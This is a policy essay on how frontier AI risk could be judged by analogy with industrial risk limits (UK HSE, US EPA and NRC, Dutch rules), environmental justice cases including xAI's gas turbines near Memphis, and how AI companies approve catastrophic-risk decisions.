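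It is also unclear who counts as worse off. An 80-year-old has fewer years ahead than a 20-year-old but has already lived many more. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the younger one has no stronger claim to it, so how long someone has already lived shouldn't matter in itself.

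Others believe that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, and that the real misfortune is dying earlier. On this view, a risky launch exposes the young to that misfortune and offers the old little, so the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom rejects the view, partly because old people's lack of interest in extra years may come from poor health that superintelligence could cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would let a child face a high risk of death to extend them.

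### Counting people not yet born

Bostrom's calculation leaves out people who don't yet exist, though he recognizes that they matter on other views and has argued in earlier work that very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake. Suppose a successful launch would end nearly all ordinary deaths, so that each year of delay leads to 62 million more deaths. The table shows how much a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to save more lives than it lost. It assumes 100 million births a year for the next thousand years and counts each future life that extinction would prevent as one life lost.

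| Who counts | Lives at stake | Necessary reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8.2 billion | 0.76 percentage points |
| People now alive and future people, discounted by 1.5% a year | 14.9 billion | 0.42 percentage points |
| People now alive and future people, all counted equally | 108 billion | 0.06 percentage points |

A delay that reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be a mistake by the first two methods and clearly worthwhile by the third. The second row uses the Green Book's 1.5% discount rate for effects on life and health, which makes a death in 50 years count a little less than half as much as a death today. The Green Book starts at 3.5% for most other effects because it assumes that people will become richer and value extra money less, but not that they will value extra years of life less.

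Jones found that giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings unlimited wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9% with a γ of 3. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 27% to 91%. The birth rate then stays the same while fewer people die, so the population grows much larger over time, and the model counts every additional person as a benefit.

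Someone who thinks that nobody loses by never being born would reject that last step and the third row of the table. Philosophers have disagreed about this for decades. If extinction is among the risks, a company that says its benefits outweigh its risks has taken a side, at least implicitly.

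## How do other dangerous industries limit unequal exposure?

Regulators of some dangerous industries limit the risk to any one person, which a cost-benefit test does not do. They set limits for the people closest to a chemical plant, a reactor or a gas field, and some also limit the chance of an accident that kills many people at once.

Britain has one of the most explicit systems for limiting unequal exposure. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates dangers from work, published it for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended it to other industries. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains the reasoning, and HSE still uses the same principles.

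### Equity, utility and technology

HSE found that safety regulators build their rules from three criteria. An equity criterion gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, usually by setting a limit on the risk anyone may be made to bear, whatever the benefits. A utility criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it would prevent. A technology criterion requires the best available controls in all circumstances.

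Each criterion has drawbacks if a regulator uses it alone. An equity criterion can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases and spend far too much on preventing them. A utility criterion sets no upper limit on risk. A technology criterion could force a furniture maker to keep its factory as clean as a medicine factory.

HSE combines the criteria of equity, utility and technology. Equity matters most for the highest risks, which HSE treats as unacceptable whatever the benefits. Utility matters more for lower risks, and HSE considers technology at every level. HSE calls risks in the middle range "tolerable", meaning that society will live with them to secure certain benefits, as long as somebody is controlling them properly. HSE adds that a tolerable risk need not be acceptable to everyone who bears it.

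### Limits for workers and the public

HSE's figures are guidelines for the yearly risk of death.

| Yearly risk of death | HSE's approach |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable, apart from exceptional cases |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

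The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers. The usual reason is that workers receive wages and training and have some choice about the job, while people living near a plant have the risk imposed on them.

These upper limits rarely affect decisions, because most industries stay well below them. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 13,000 British workers in farming, forestry and related jobs died at work, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction. HSE often acts on much smaller risks when they fall unfairly on particular people. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from domestic gas, averaged over the whole population, was about 1 in 1.5 million. That was low enough to count as broadly acceptable, but some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants, many of them young. If 2% of the population had borne all the risk, each would have faced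 a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 30,000. HSE took enforcement action against landlords despite the low average.

HSE usually assesses the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed relation to the hazard, such as someone who is always at home in the house nearest a plant. This avoids averages that would hide the higher risk to some people, and the assessor doesn't need to know who lives in the house.

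HSE is stricter about new housing near chemical plants. It advises against most significant developments where the hypothetical resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, and does not object on safety grounds below 1 in a million. Between those levels, it considers how many people would live there, how vulnerable they are and how long they would be exposed. Schools, hospitals and old people's homes have different criteria because their occupants are more vulnerable. HSE can be strict because refusing permission for a house costs much less than making an existing neighborhood safe.

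### As low as reasonably practicable

Even when a risk is within the limit, British law requires the company to make it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The company must adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the cost, time or trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces this test to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*.

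In HSE's examples, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. Most cases are harder to judge, and inspectors usually start from established good practice agreed between HSE, employers, trade unions and others. If a new technology has no established practice, a company should follow whatever existing practice fits and then consider what else it could do.

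ALARP often requires safety measures that an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject because they cost slightly more than the harm they prevent. HSE has no fixed formula, but the rules of thumb it describes allow costs of up to three times the benefits for workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. If a life is valued at $10 million, a measure that prevented one death among the public could therefore be mandatory at a cost of $20 million if the risk was low, or $100 million if it was high.

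HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, also allowed inspectors to raise this factor when many children or elderly people lived near a chemical site, or when a hospital was nearby. Children, elderly people and hospital patients are harder to evacuate and may be more susceptible to the hazard. Raising the factor worked like applying a distributional weight based on vulnerability instead of income.

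Critics think the duty can go too far. In 2011 a judge in the UK's highest court called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the law, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. In 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation complained that ALARP sometimes works as a "ratchet" that requires ever-lower risks for negligible benefits, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) gives the example of nuclear sites, where the regulator's guidance led to a public radiation target of 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The government planned to define "grossly disproportionate" in law by the end of 2026, but it was not reviewing HSE's underlying framework.

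### The curve for accidents that kill many people

Engineers usually express limits on societal risk with an F–N curve, which shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people. Suppose that each year a plant has a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that kills 10 people and a 1 in 100,000 chance of one that kills 200. The yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least 10 people is the sum of the two, or about 1 in 1,960. The frequency of accidents that kill at least 100 is 1 in 100,000.

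HSE proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site should be considered intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this figure on a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where safety experts studied a cluster of oil and gas installations in the 1970s and 1980s. After improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk there just tolerable.

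To extend the limit to accidents of other sizes, HSE's guidance for chemical sites assumed a slope of −1 on a chart with logarithmic scales. An accident that kills ten times as many people must then be ten times less likely, so F multiplied by N stays constant:

50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, so F(N) = 0.01/N

The limit is therefore 1 in 10,000 for at least 100 deaths and 1 in 100,000 for at least 1,000. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is stricter. In a 2026 consultation draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* sets the unacceptable level at 1 in 100,000 a year for 100 or more radiation deaths, including deaths that happen years later. It sets separate levels for the risk to any individual. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for a British reactor design assesses both kinds of risk.

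HSE has applied the limit on large accidents less strictly than the limit on individual risk. It once estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the Canvey figure. Under the withdrawn guidance, inspectors did not force companies to reduce risks that were high only because one accident could kill many people, but companies were supposed to make cheap improvements voluntarily.

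### Applying the British limits to releases A, B and C

The three hypothetical releases each cause 10 expected deaths a year in a population of 100 million, but the British tests treat them differently.

| | Release A | Release B | Release C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest individual risk | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Result of the individual test | Broadly acceptable | Tolerable if ALARP | Broadly acceptable |
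| Largest number of deaths in one event | 1 | 1 | 100 million |
| Yearly chance of an event that large | Not a mass accident | Not a mass accident | 1 in 10 million |
| Limit from the extended curve | Does not apply | Does not apply | 1 in 10 billion |

Release B would not be forbidden, because each exposed person's risk is a tenth of the upper limit for the public, but somebody would have to reduce that risk as far as reasonably practicable. If each life saved is valued at $10 million, the new control software for the water plants would pay for itself in a year, so its cost would not be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

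Release C passes the individual test but exceeds the extended curve by a factor of 1,000. It would pass HSE's published criterion, which allows an accident that kills at least 50 people up to once in 5,000 years. Its frequency is 1 in 10 million, so it fails only when the curve is extended beyond 100,000 deaths.

Such an extension is a thought experiment. HSE warned that its criterion might not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, let alone an event two million times larger than the one it described. The factor of 1,000 is a ratio of expected deaths and includes no special aversion to catastrophe. An accident on the line has an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year, whatever its size, while release C has an expected toll of 10. A thousand chemical plants, each with a separate possible accident exactly at the limit, would together also have an expected toll of 10 deaths a year.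 The verdict on C depends partly on whether a release that affects a whole country should get the same allowance as one chemical plant.

Conversely, an individual limit can allow many deaths when a hazard reaches a huge population. A yearly risk of death just under 1 in a million would be broadly acceptable for each person, but in a population of 100 million it would mean almost 100 deaths a year. HSE recognizes that a hazard can pass the individual test and still be unacceptable because the small risks to each person add up.

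### Reactors, factories and aircraft in the United States

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set safety goals for people who live near reactors. For the average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Americans had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal was about 1 in 2 million. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from other causes, or roughly 1 in 500,000 a year.

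The goals keep the risk to neighbors from being hidden in a national average, but they still average over the neighbors. Suppose 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant. If 100 of them face a risk of 4 in a million and the other 900 face 1 in 10 million, the average is 0.49 in a million. The plant meets the goal of 0.5 in a million even though 100 people face eight times that level.

The Clean Air Act requires regulators to consider the risk to the most exposed person. Factories that emit toxic pollutants must first install controls based on what the best-performing plants achieve. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then examines the risk that remains, which the law calls residual risk. If a cancer-causing pollutant still gives the most exposed person a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million or more, the agency must decide whether the public needs further protection.

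The EPA uses a two-step method from its 1989 rule on benzene. It first decides, regardless of cost, whether the risk to the most exposed person is acceptable. It presumes that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable, and has traditionally assumed that this person breathes the pollutant at its highest concentration for 70 years. It then considers whether stricter controls are needed to provide an ample margin of safety, this time taking into account costs and the number of people exposed.

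Release B would look worse under the EPA's rule than under HSE's. A yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 adds up to about 7 in 10,000 over 70 years, which is seven times the level the EPA presumes acceptable. The comparison is rough, because release B causes deaths and the EPA's rule covers cancers that people may survive. The EPA usually applies the limit to one type of factory at a time, so someone who lives near several types can face a higher total risk.

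Aviation rules set a risk limit for the aircraft. Koessler and colleagues report that the chance of any one failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators wanted such failures, across all of a plane's systems, to cause no more than about one catastrophe in 10 million flight-hours. They assumed that a plane had about 100 possible failures of this kind, so they allowed each one a hundredth of the total.

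The rule protects people on the ground too, but it doesn't limit the risk to someone who lives under a busy flight path. Britain has addressed that risk separately by restricting new building near the ends of busy runways, in zones originally based on a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk that a crash would kill a permanent resident.

American rules also give some vulnerable groups more protection. Koessler and colleagues note that oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, which people can't easily leave.

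### Dutch limits by location

The Netherlands' main limit on the risk from chemical plants applies to places. Engineers calculate, for each point around a plant, the yearly chance that an accident would kill an unprotected person who stayed there all the time. Homes, schools and hospitals generally may not be located where this chance is above 1 in a million. Planners can draw the limit as a line on a map, and it also protects people who move in later.

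For accidents with many victims, the Dutch used a guide value that becomes stricter much faster than the British one:

F(N) = 0.001/N²

| Deaths in one accident | British line, 0.01/N | Dutch guide, 0.001/N² |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| At least 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The Dutch formula is disproportionately strict about large accidents. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. If the formula were extended to 100 million deaths, release C would exceed the guide value by a factor of a trillion. But local authorities could permit a plant above the guide value if they explained why. Since 2024, Dutch planning law has relied more on mapping the areas where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could harm people indoors.

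The Dutch accept a higher individual risk from floods than from chemical plants. Reducing flood risk in a country partly below sea level costs more than moving a chemical tank. Under standards that took effect in 2017, no one living behind the main dikes should face a yearly risk of dying in a flood above 1 in 100,000 by 2050. Release B would just meet this standard but exceed the limit for chemical plants tenfold.

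### Gas and earthquakes in Groningen

The Dutch had no such limit when they began extracting gas from under the northern province of Groningen in 1963. The field heated homes across the country and, according to a later parliamentary inquiry, earned the state about €363 billion. Shell and ExxonMobil, which owned the operating company, earned about €66 billion. Extracting the gas compacted the rock and caused earthquakes that damaged tens of thousands of buildings in the province.

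In August 2012 an earthquake of magnitude 3.6 struck near the village of Huizinge. The following January, the mining regulator advised the government to cut production as quickly as was realistic. The government ordered more research, and production in 2013 rose to about 54 billion cubic meters, the most in decades. In 2015 the Dutch Safety Board concluded that residents' safety had played no part in decisions about extraction until 2013.

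Later that year, a committee recommended a limit of 1 in 100,000 on anyone's yearly risk of dying in a building because of an earthquake, and the government adopted it. Owners of houses above the limit were entitled to have them strengthened, and houses with a risk above 1 in 10,000 were the most urgent. The program eventually covered roughly 27,000 buildings. It went slowly, and estimates of which houses were unsafe changed as production fell and the risk models changed. Neighbors in similar houses sometimes received different assessments.

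After another strong earthquake in January 2018, the government decided to end extraction. Production stopped in October 2023, and a law closed the field permanently in 2024. Earthquakes can continue for years because the pressure underground is still evening out.

The limit addressed the danger of collapsing buildings, but no earthquake had killed anyone. Most residents suffered instead from cracked walls, long disputes over compensation, and homes they could not sell or did not feel safe in. Researchers found more stress-related health problems among people whose homes had been damaged repeatedly. A limit on deaths could not account for these losses. To make compensation easier, Dutch law has presumed since the end of 2016 that typical earthquake damage in the area came from gas extraction, so the operator has to prove otherwise.

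The inquiry concluded in 2023 that the state and the companies had systematically ignored the interests of people in Groningen. The government then promised the region €22 billion over 30 years, about 6% of what the state had earned from the gas. The state had approved the extraction and received most of the money while the residents bore the risk, a combination of roles that Hansson's ethical risk analysis is meant to identify. Dutch officials already used individual risk limits for chemical plants, but Groningen's residents had no such protection from earthquakes until a limit was set for those too.

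### What carries over to AI

All these limits depend on knowing roughly where the danger is. Planners can keep houses away from a chemical plant, and engineers can use weather records to estimate where a radioactive cloud would go. But a frontier model has no site boundary to plan around. Someone could use it in one country to attack a water plant in another, and moving elsewhere would not protect anyone from an engineered virus.

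A developer could still use HSE's hypothetical person. That person could be a patient in a town whose only hospital runs on outdated software, or an older person in a country with few hospital beds. Descriptions of exposed groups work best for hazards with familiar targets.

The group of people at risk from AI also changes faster than the population around a plant. A town leaves the group when it replaces its control software, and another may join when someone discovers a new flaw. A regulator could use a census to count the people near a reactor, but it would need to keep checking who was at risk from AI. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating the misuse of frontier systems are still immature, partly because the systems' capabilities depend on how people prompt them and which tools they connect.

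Another problem is that it takes a very long record without accidents to show that a risk is low. After a number of years without an accident, a statistician can be 95% confident only that the yearly rate is below about three divided by that number. Showing directly that a reactor's accident rate is below 1 in 10,000 per year would therefore take about 30,000 years of operation without an accident. If twelve AI developers each went three years without causing a catastrophe, their 36 combined years would only rule out rates above about 1 in 12 per company per year, at the same level of confidence. Even this assumes that the risk stays the same, while companies keep releasing more capable models.

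Nuclear engineers have few accidents to study, so they estimate risk by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. AI developers can test safeguards separately too, but the results are less reliable because attackers look for weaknesses and share what they find. The same trick may also defeat several safeguards.

At a meeting during the 2025 AI Action Summit, experts from the nuclear, aviation and AI industries discussed whether AI could have similar limits. According to an OECD summary, some participants saw obstacles in the lack of past incidents and the many uses of general-purpose systems. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed limits for it. That precedent is a good reason to start work on limits before the statistics are reliable, but it isn't a reason to trust the first estimates.

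The duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable depends less on precise estimates. If a safeguard is cheap and would clearly prevent serious harm, a company should adopt it even if nobody knows whether the risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The company has to justify leaving a safeguard out, so the people exposed don't have to prove they need it. But for most risks, "reasonably practicable" means following good practice, and frontier AI companies are still developing much of that practice for their own industry. HSE doesn't automatically require the highest standard a few companies have adopted, so one careful developer would not necessarily raise the standard for the rest.

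ONR tells its inspectors not to accept a justification that relies solely on averaging a short period of high risk over a longer one. Suppose a new model can find flaws in the software of water plants, and the plants take a month to repair them. If residents faced a risk equivalent to 1 in 5,000 a year during that month, and none for the rest of the year, their average risk over the year would be 1 in 60,000. That is well below HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000, although the risk during the month was twice the limit. A company should also show that it has controls for the dangerous period, ways to monitor it, and a means of reversing course if something goes wrong. An AI developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights people have already downloaded.

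## What does environmental justice say about exposure and about who decides?

The risk limits for chemical plants and reactors apply once somebody has decided where to build. Researchers in environmental justice also study why a plant ended up in a particular neighborhood, how much pollution the residents already lived with, and whether they had any influence on the decision. The field began with disputes over toxic waste in the United States. The gas turbines that power xAI's data centers around Memphis now give it a direct AI case.

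### Toxic waste and race

In 1978 waste haulers illegally sprayed oil containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, along about 240 miles of North Carolina roads. The state decided to bury the contaminated soil in a landfill in Warren County, one of its poorest counties, where most residents were Black. Protesters tried to block the trucks in 1982, and police made more than 500 arrests, but the state filled the landfill.

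Police also arrested Walter Fauntroy, the District of Columbia's delegate to Congress, who then asked the General Accounting Office to investigate. In 1983 the office reported on four hazardous waste landfills in eight southeastern states. Black people were the majority in the communities around three of them.

Four landfills were too few to establish a national pattern, so the United Church of Christ's Commission for Racial Justice did a larger study, *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987). Its researchers compared the ZIP codes of 415 commercial hazardous waste facilities with ZIP codes that had no facility. They tested whether the facilities' locations were associated with race, household income, home values, the amount of hazardous waste that local industry produced, or the number of uncontrolled waste sites nearby.

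| Facilities in the ZIP code | Average minority share of the population |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| One | 24% |
| Two or more, or one of the country's five largest landfills | 38% |

Race predicted the location of facilities better than any other factor the study tested, including income, even after accounting for differences between regions and between urban and rural areas. But the study compared places at a single point in time, so it could not show how the pattern arose. It also didn't measure how much pollution reached people or whether it made them ill.

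### Who lives near a hazard, and who came first?

A ZIP code can extend for many miles, so some of the people the researchers counted as neighbors lived far from the waste. In 1994 Anderton and colleagues, funded by a waste company, used census tracts, which are smaller. They found no significant difference in the share of Black residents between tracts with a facility and other tracts in the same metropolitan areas. But when they included all tracts within about 2.5 miles of a facility, the minority share was higher.

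Smaller areas can mislead too. Suppose a waste plant stands at the edge of a tract whose 1,000 white residents live two miles away, while 5,000 Black residents live just across the road in the next tract. A researcher who looks only at the plant's tract will conclude that its neighbors are white. Mohai and Saha avoided this problem in 2006 by counting everyone within a fixed distance of each facility, and found larger racial disparities than most earlier studies had. A 2007 update of the church's report used the same approach and found that people of color made up 56% of residents within three kilometers of a facility and 30% of residents elsewhere.

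Distance is still only a rough guide to exposure, because wind and the height of a smokestack can carry pollution past the nearest houses.

Researchers also disagreed about whether companies put facilities in minority neighborhoods or minority residents moved in later because housing near the facilities was cheap. In 1997, Been and Gupta reported that companies opening facilities in the 1970s and 1980s had placed them in areas with disproportionately many Hispanic residents. They found no substantial evidence of this for Black residents, and little evidence that the facilities had caused minority residents to move in. In 2015, Mohai and Saha used their distance-based method and concluded that companies had mostly chosen places where the minority share of the population was already high and rising.

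Whether the hazard or the poor families came first affects the remedy, but not the pollution residents breathe. Better rules about where to build can prevent unfair siting, but they won't help much if low rents later draw poor families towards the hazard.

### Distribution, procedure, recognition and cumulative burden

Environmental justice scholars usually distinguish several aspects of fairness in a decision. Fair distribution concerns who gets the pollution and who gets the benefits. Fair procedure requires that the people affected have timely information, a real chance to take part, and some way to challenge the result. Recognition means taking their experience and way of life seriously. A company could hold a well-attended public meeting and still fail at recognition if its staff dismissed every complaint about noise as ignorance.

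Cumulative burden is the combined effect of all the hazards and disadvantages a community faces. Suppose five factories each add a lifetime cancer risk of 0.4 in 10,000 for the same family. Each risk is below the 1 in 10,000 that the EPA presumes acceptable, but together they add up to 2 in 10,000. Asthma or a lack of medical care could make the same pollution more harmful.

A 2020 New Jersey law requires regulators to consider existing environmental and health stresses before they permit certain facilities in overburdened communities, which the state defines by income, race and English proficiency. Regulators must generally refuse a new facility that would leave such a community with a disproportionate burden, unless the facility serves a compelling public interest there.

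### Federal policy after 2025

President Clinton ordered federal agencies in 1994 to address disproportionate harm to minority and low-income communities, and President Biden expanded this policy in 2023. Neither executive order gave residents a right to sue, and President Trump revoked both in January 2025. The EPA took down EJScreen, its public map of pollution and demographics, but outside groups published copies. In March 2025, the agency announced that it would close its environmental justice offices.

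Congress did not repeal the laws that residents mainly rely on. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act still prohibits recipients of federal money from intentionally discriminating by race. Challenging a policy only because of its unequal effects is much harder. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private citizens could not sue on that basis under Title VI, and the Justice Department dropped its own rules against such effects in December 2025. The Clean Air Act still requires permits for large sources of pollution, whoever lives nearby, and lets citizens sue to enforce those permits.

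### The gas turbines around Memphis

xAI, now part of SpaceX, trains its chatbot Grok in the Memphis area. It opened its first data center there, Colossus 1, in 2024 near Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood, and powered it partly with gas turbines that had no air permits. The county health department permitted 15 turbines in July 2025. Tests for the city that June found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they did not cover ozone. University of Tennessee researchers who used satellite data reported that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide near the site had risen by 79%. A peak says little about the average that residents breathed, and two days of testing say little about a year.

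The larger dispute concerns Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis with most of its turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, xAI brought in portable turbines because the grid could not deliver enough electricity soon enough. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that it didn't need permits, since the turbines sat on trailers and each would stay for less than a year.

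The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), the company installed 27 turbines between August and December 2025, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. By July 2026 regulators had counted 69 turbines, and Gaffney puts the site's capacity at about 1,775 megawatts, comparable to the largest power plants in the state.

The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. These gases help form smog, and a new plant that could emit 250 tons a year counts as a major source. The turbines could also emit 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. Only 14 of the 27 had equipment for removing nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later estimate of over 5,000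 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. These figures are allegations about how much the plant could emit and don't show the concentration of pollution at anyone's house.

The NAACP says monitors in the surrounding county have recorded ozone levels above the federal standard in recent years, even though the county officially meets it. Memphis also has high rates of emergency visits and deaths from asthma. An extra ton of smog-forming gas may therefore do more harm there than in a place with clean air and healthier residents.

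The racial makeup of the exposed group depends on which area is counted. About 39% of residents in Southaven are Black, and more than half in neighboring Horn Lake are. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, reports that about 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black. A study of Southaven alone would leave out these Tennessee residents, although the pollution crosses the state line.

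Gaffney interviewed Taylor Logsdon, who bought a house in Southaven for $79,000 about 11 years ago, long before the turbines arrived. Logsdon's husband earns $21 an hour as a landscaper, and Logsdon doubts the family could afford to move. The children say the noise keeps them awake. Other residents have brought a separate class action over noise, lost sleep and property values, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

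### The permit dispute

A company that applies for a major permit has to model the effect on local air, install the best available pollution controls and give the public a chance to comment. The regulator treated the turbines as mobile and temporary, which let xAI start running them without any of these steps.

Mississippi did require a permit for a permanent plant of 41 turbines at the site, and granted it in March 2026. The NAACP (2026) complained that officials had held the hearing on an election day, nearly three hours from the affected communities. Residents had a formal right to take part, but those who worked hourly shifts or had no car would have found it hard to attend.

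xAI argued that it had relied on the state's advice about the temporary turbines. The governor, the Justice Department and the Pentagon's chief AI officer all supported its request to dismiss the case. The Justice Department cited national security and its own authority over enforcement, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The Pentagon official told the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. The Pentagon was also a customer, with a contract worth up to $200 million. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, replied in Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI* that the government was turning communities into "sacrifice zones".

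On October 19, the court refused the Justice Department's request to end the case. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss it. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), Brown accepted that the regulator had told xAI its position but held that this did not bind the court. She also held that the plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules. Brown rejected the argument that citizen suits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional. Her ruling lets the case continue but is not a final judgment that xAI broke the law. According to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026), the Justice Department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the lawsuit.

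Hardiman (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* that the company agreed with the state in July to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027, and had removed 11 by the end of August. It also agreed to monitor emissions. Environmental groups told the Memphis Flyer that the agreement would allow illegal pollution for another year. Harress (2026) reports in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that residents will live near a permanent 1.2-gigawatt gas plant even after the temporary turbines are gone, and that SpaceX announced two more data centers at the site in the fall.

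Delay placed a heavy burden on residents, but it may have cost the company little relative to its revenue. An energy-data firm that Gaffney cites estimates that AI data centers can earn at least $10 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, 495 megawatts would bring in about $13.6 million a day. The maximum civil penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, which is less than 1% of that daily revenue for one violation and about a quarter for 27.

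### Why a safety framework leaves out the turbines

Developers designed their safety frameworks for harm that a model causes or helps someone cause. xAI's framework concerns misuse and loss of control, so it would not cover pollution from the turbines, however safe Grok is. That harm is also gradual. Suppose, for illustration, that pollution from a power plant raised the yearly risk of death by 1 in 20,000 for 200,000 people. About 10 more of them would die each year, or 100 over a decade. These deaths would not count under California's frontier AI law, because no single incident would hurt more than 50 people and no model would have helped with a weapon or an attack.

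Anthropic prefers to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, which makes practical sense here. Air pollution already has its own experts, monitors and courts. A biosecurity team would probably add little by reviewing a turbine permit, and a risk report that covered every harm from running an AI company would be long and hard to use.

That argument is sound if the other laws work. In Southaven, however, the state exempted the turbines and the federal government opposed the people trying to enforce the law, so residents had to rely on a citizen suit, which the NAACP filed about eight months after the first turbines arrived. A narrow framework is also harder to defend when a company weighs its risks against the broad benefits of its models. If the company counts a new drug as a benefit of AI, it should also count the air pollution from training the model as a harm, even if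 somebody else regulates that pollution.

### Who approves catastrophic risk today

The residents of Southaven could at least travel to a hearing and find a court that would take their case. People exposed to an engineered virus or a cyberattack have no comparable part in the decision to release a frontier model.

At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report and collect comments from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members help choose the board and have no financial stake in the company. If the argument that Anthropic adds little to the existing risk plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve the report.

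OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses safeguards and makes recommendations. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that the directors of the company's Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for the purposes of EU law.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who normally decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate |
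| Role of the board | Hears of the decision, and must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Oversees the process and can reverse a decision |
| Outside experts | Must review some reports on highly capable models | May give advice |
| People exposed to the risk | No formal role | No formal role, though the company may ask "other stakeholders" for input |

Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings, but they cannot block a release. They receive the report around the time it goes to the board, so under the current procedure they comment after the executives have decided. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished earlier.

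These checks make it harder for one careless executive to put the public at risk, but they give no vote to people whose main connection with the company is that it might harm them. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

### How much AI risk will the public tolerate?

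In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated from accident statistics that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones with similar benefits. Later researchers disputed the number, but if the basic idea is right, people may object to a risk from AI that they would accept from skiing.

Surveys suggest that Americans are wary of AI. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 43% of American adults expected AI to harm them personally and 24% expected it to benefit them. Among the AI experts it surveyed, 15% expected harm and 76% expected benefits. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, found the same year that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% wanted fast development with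 little regulation.

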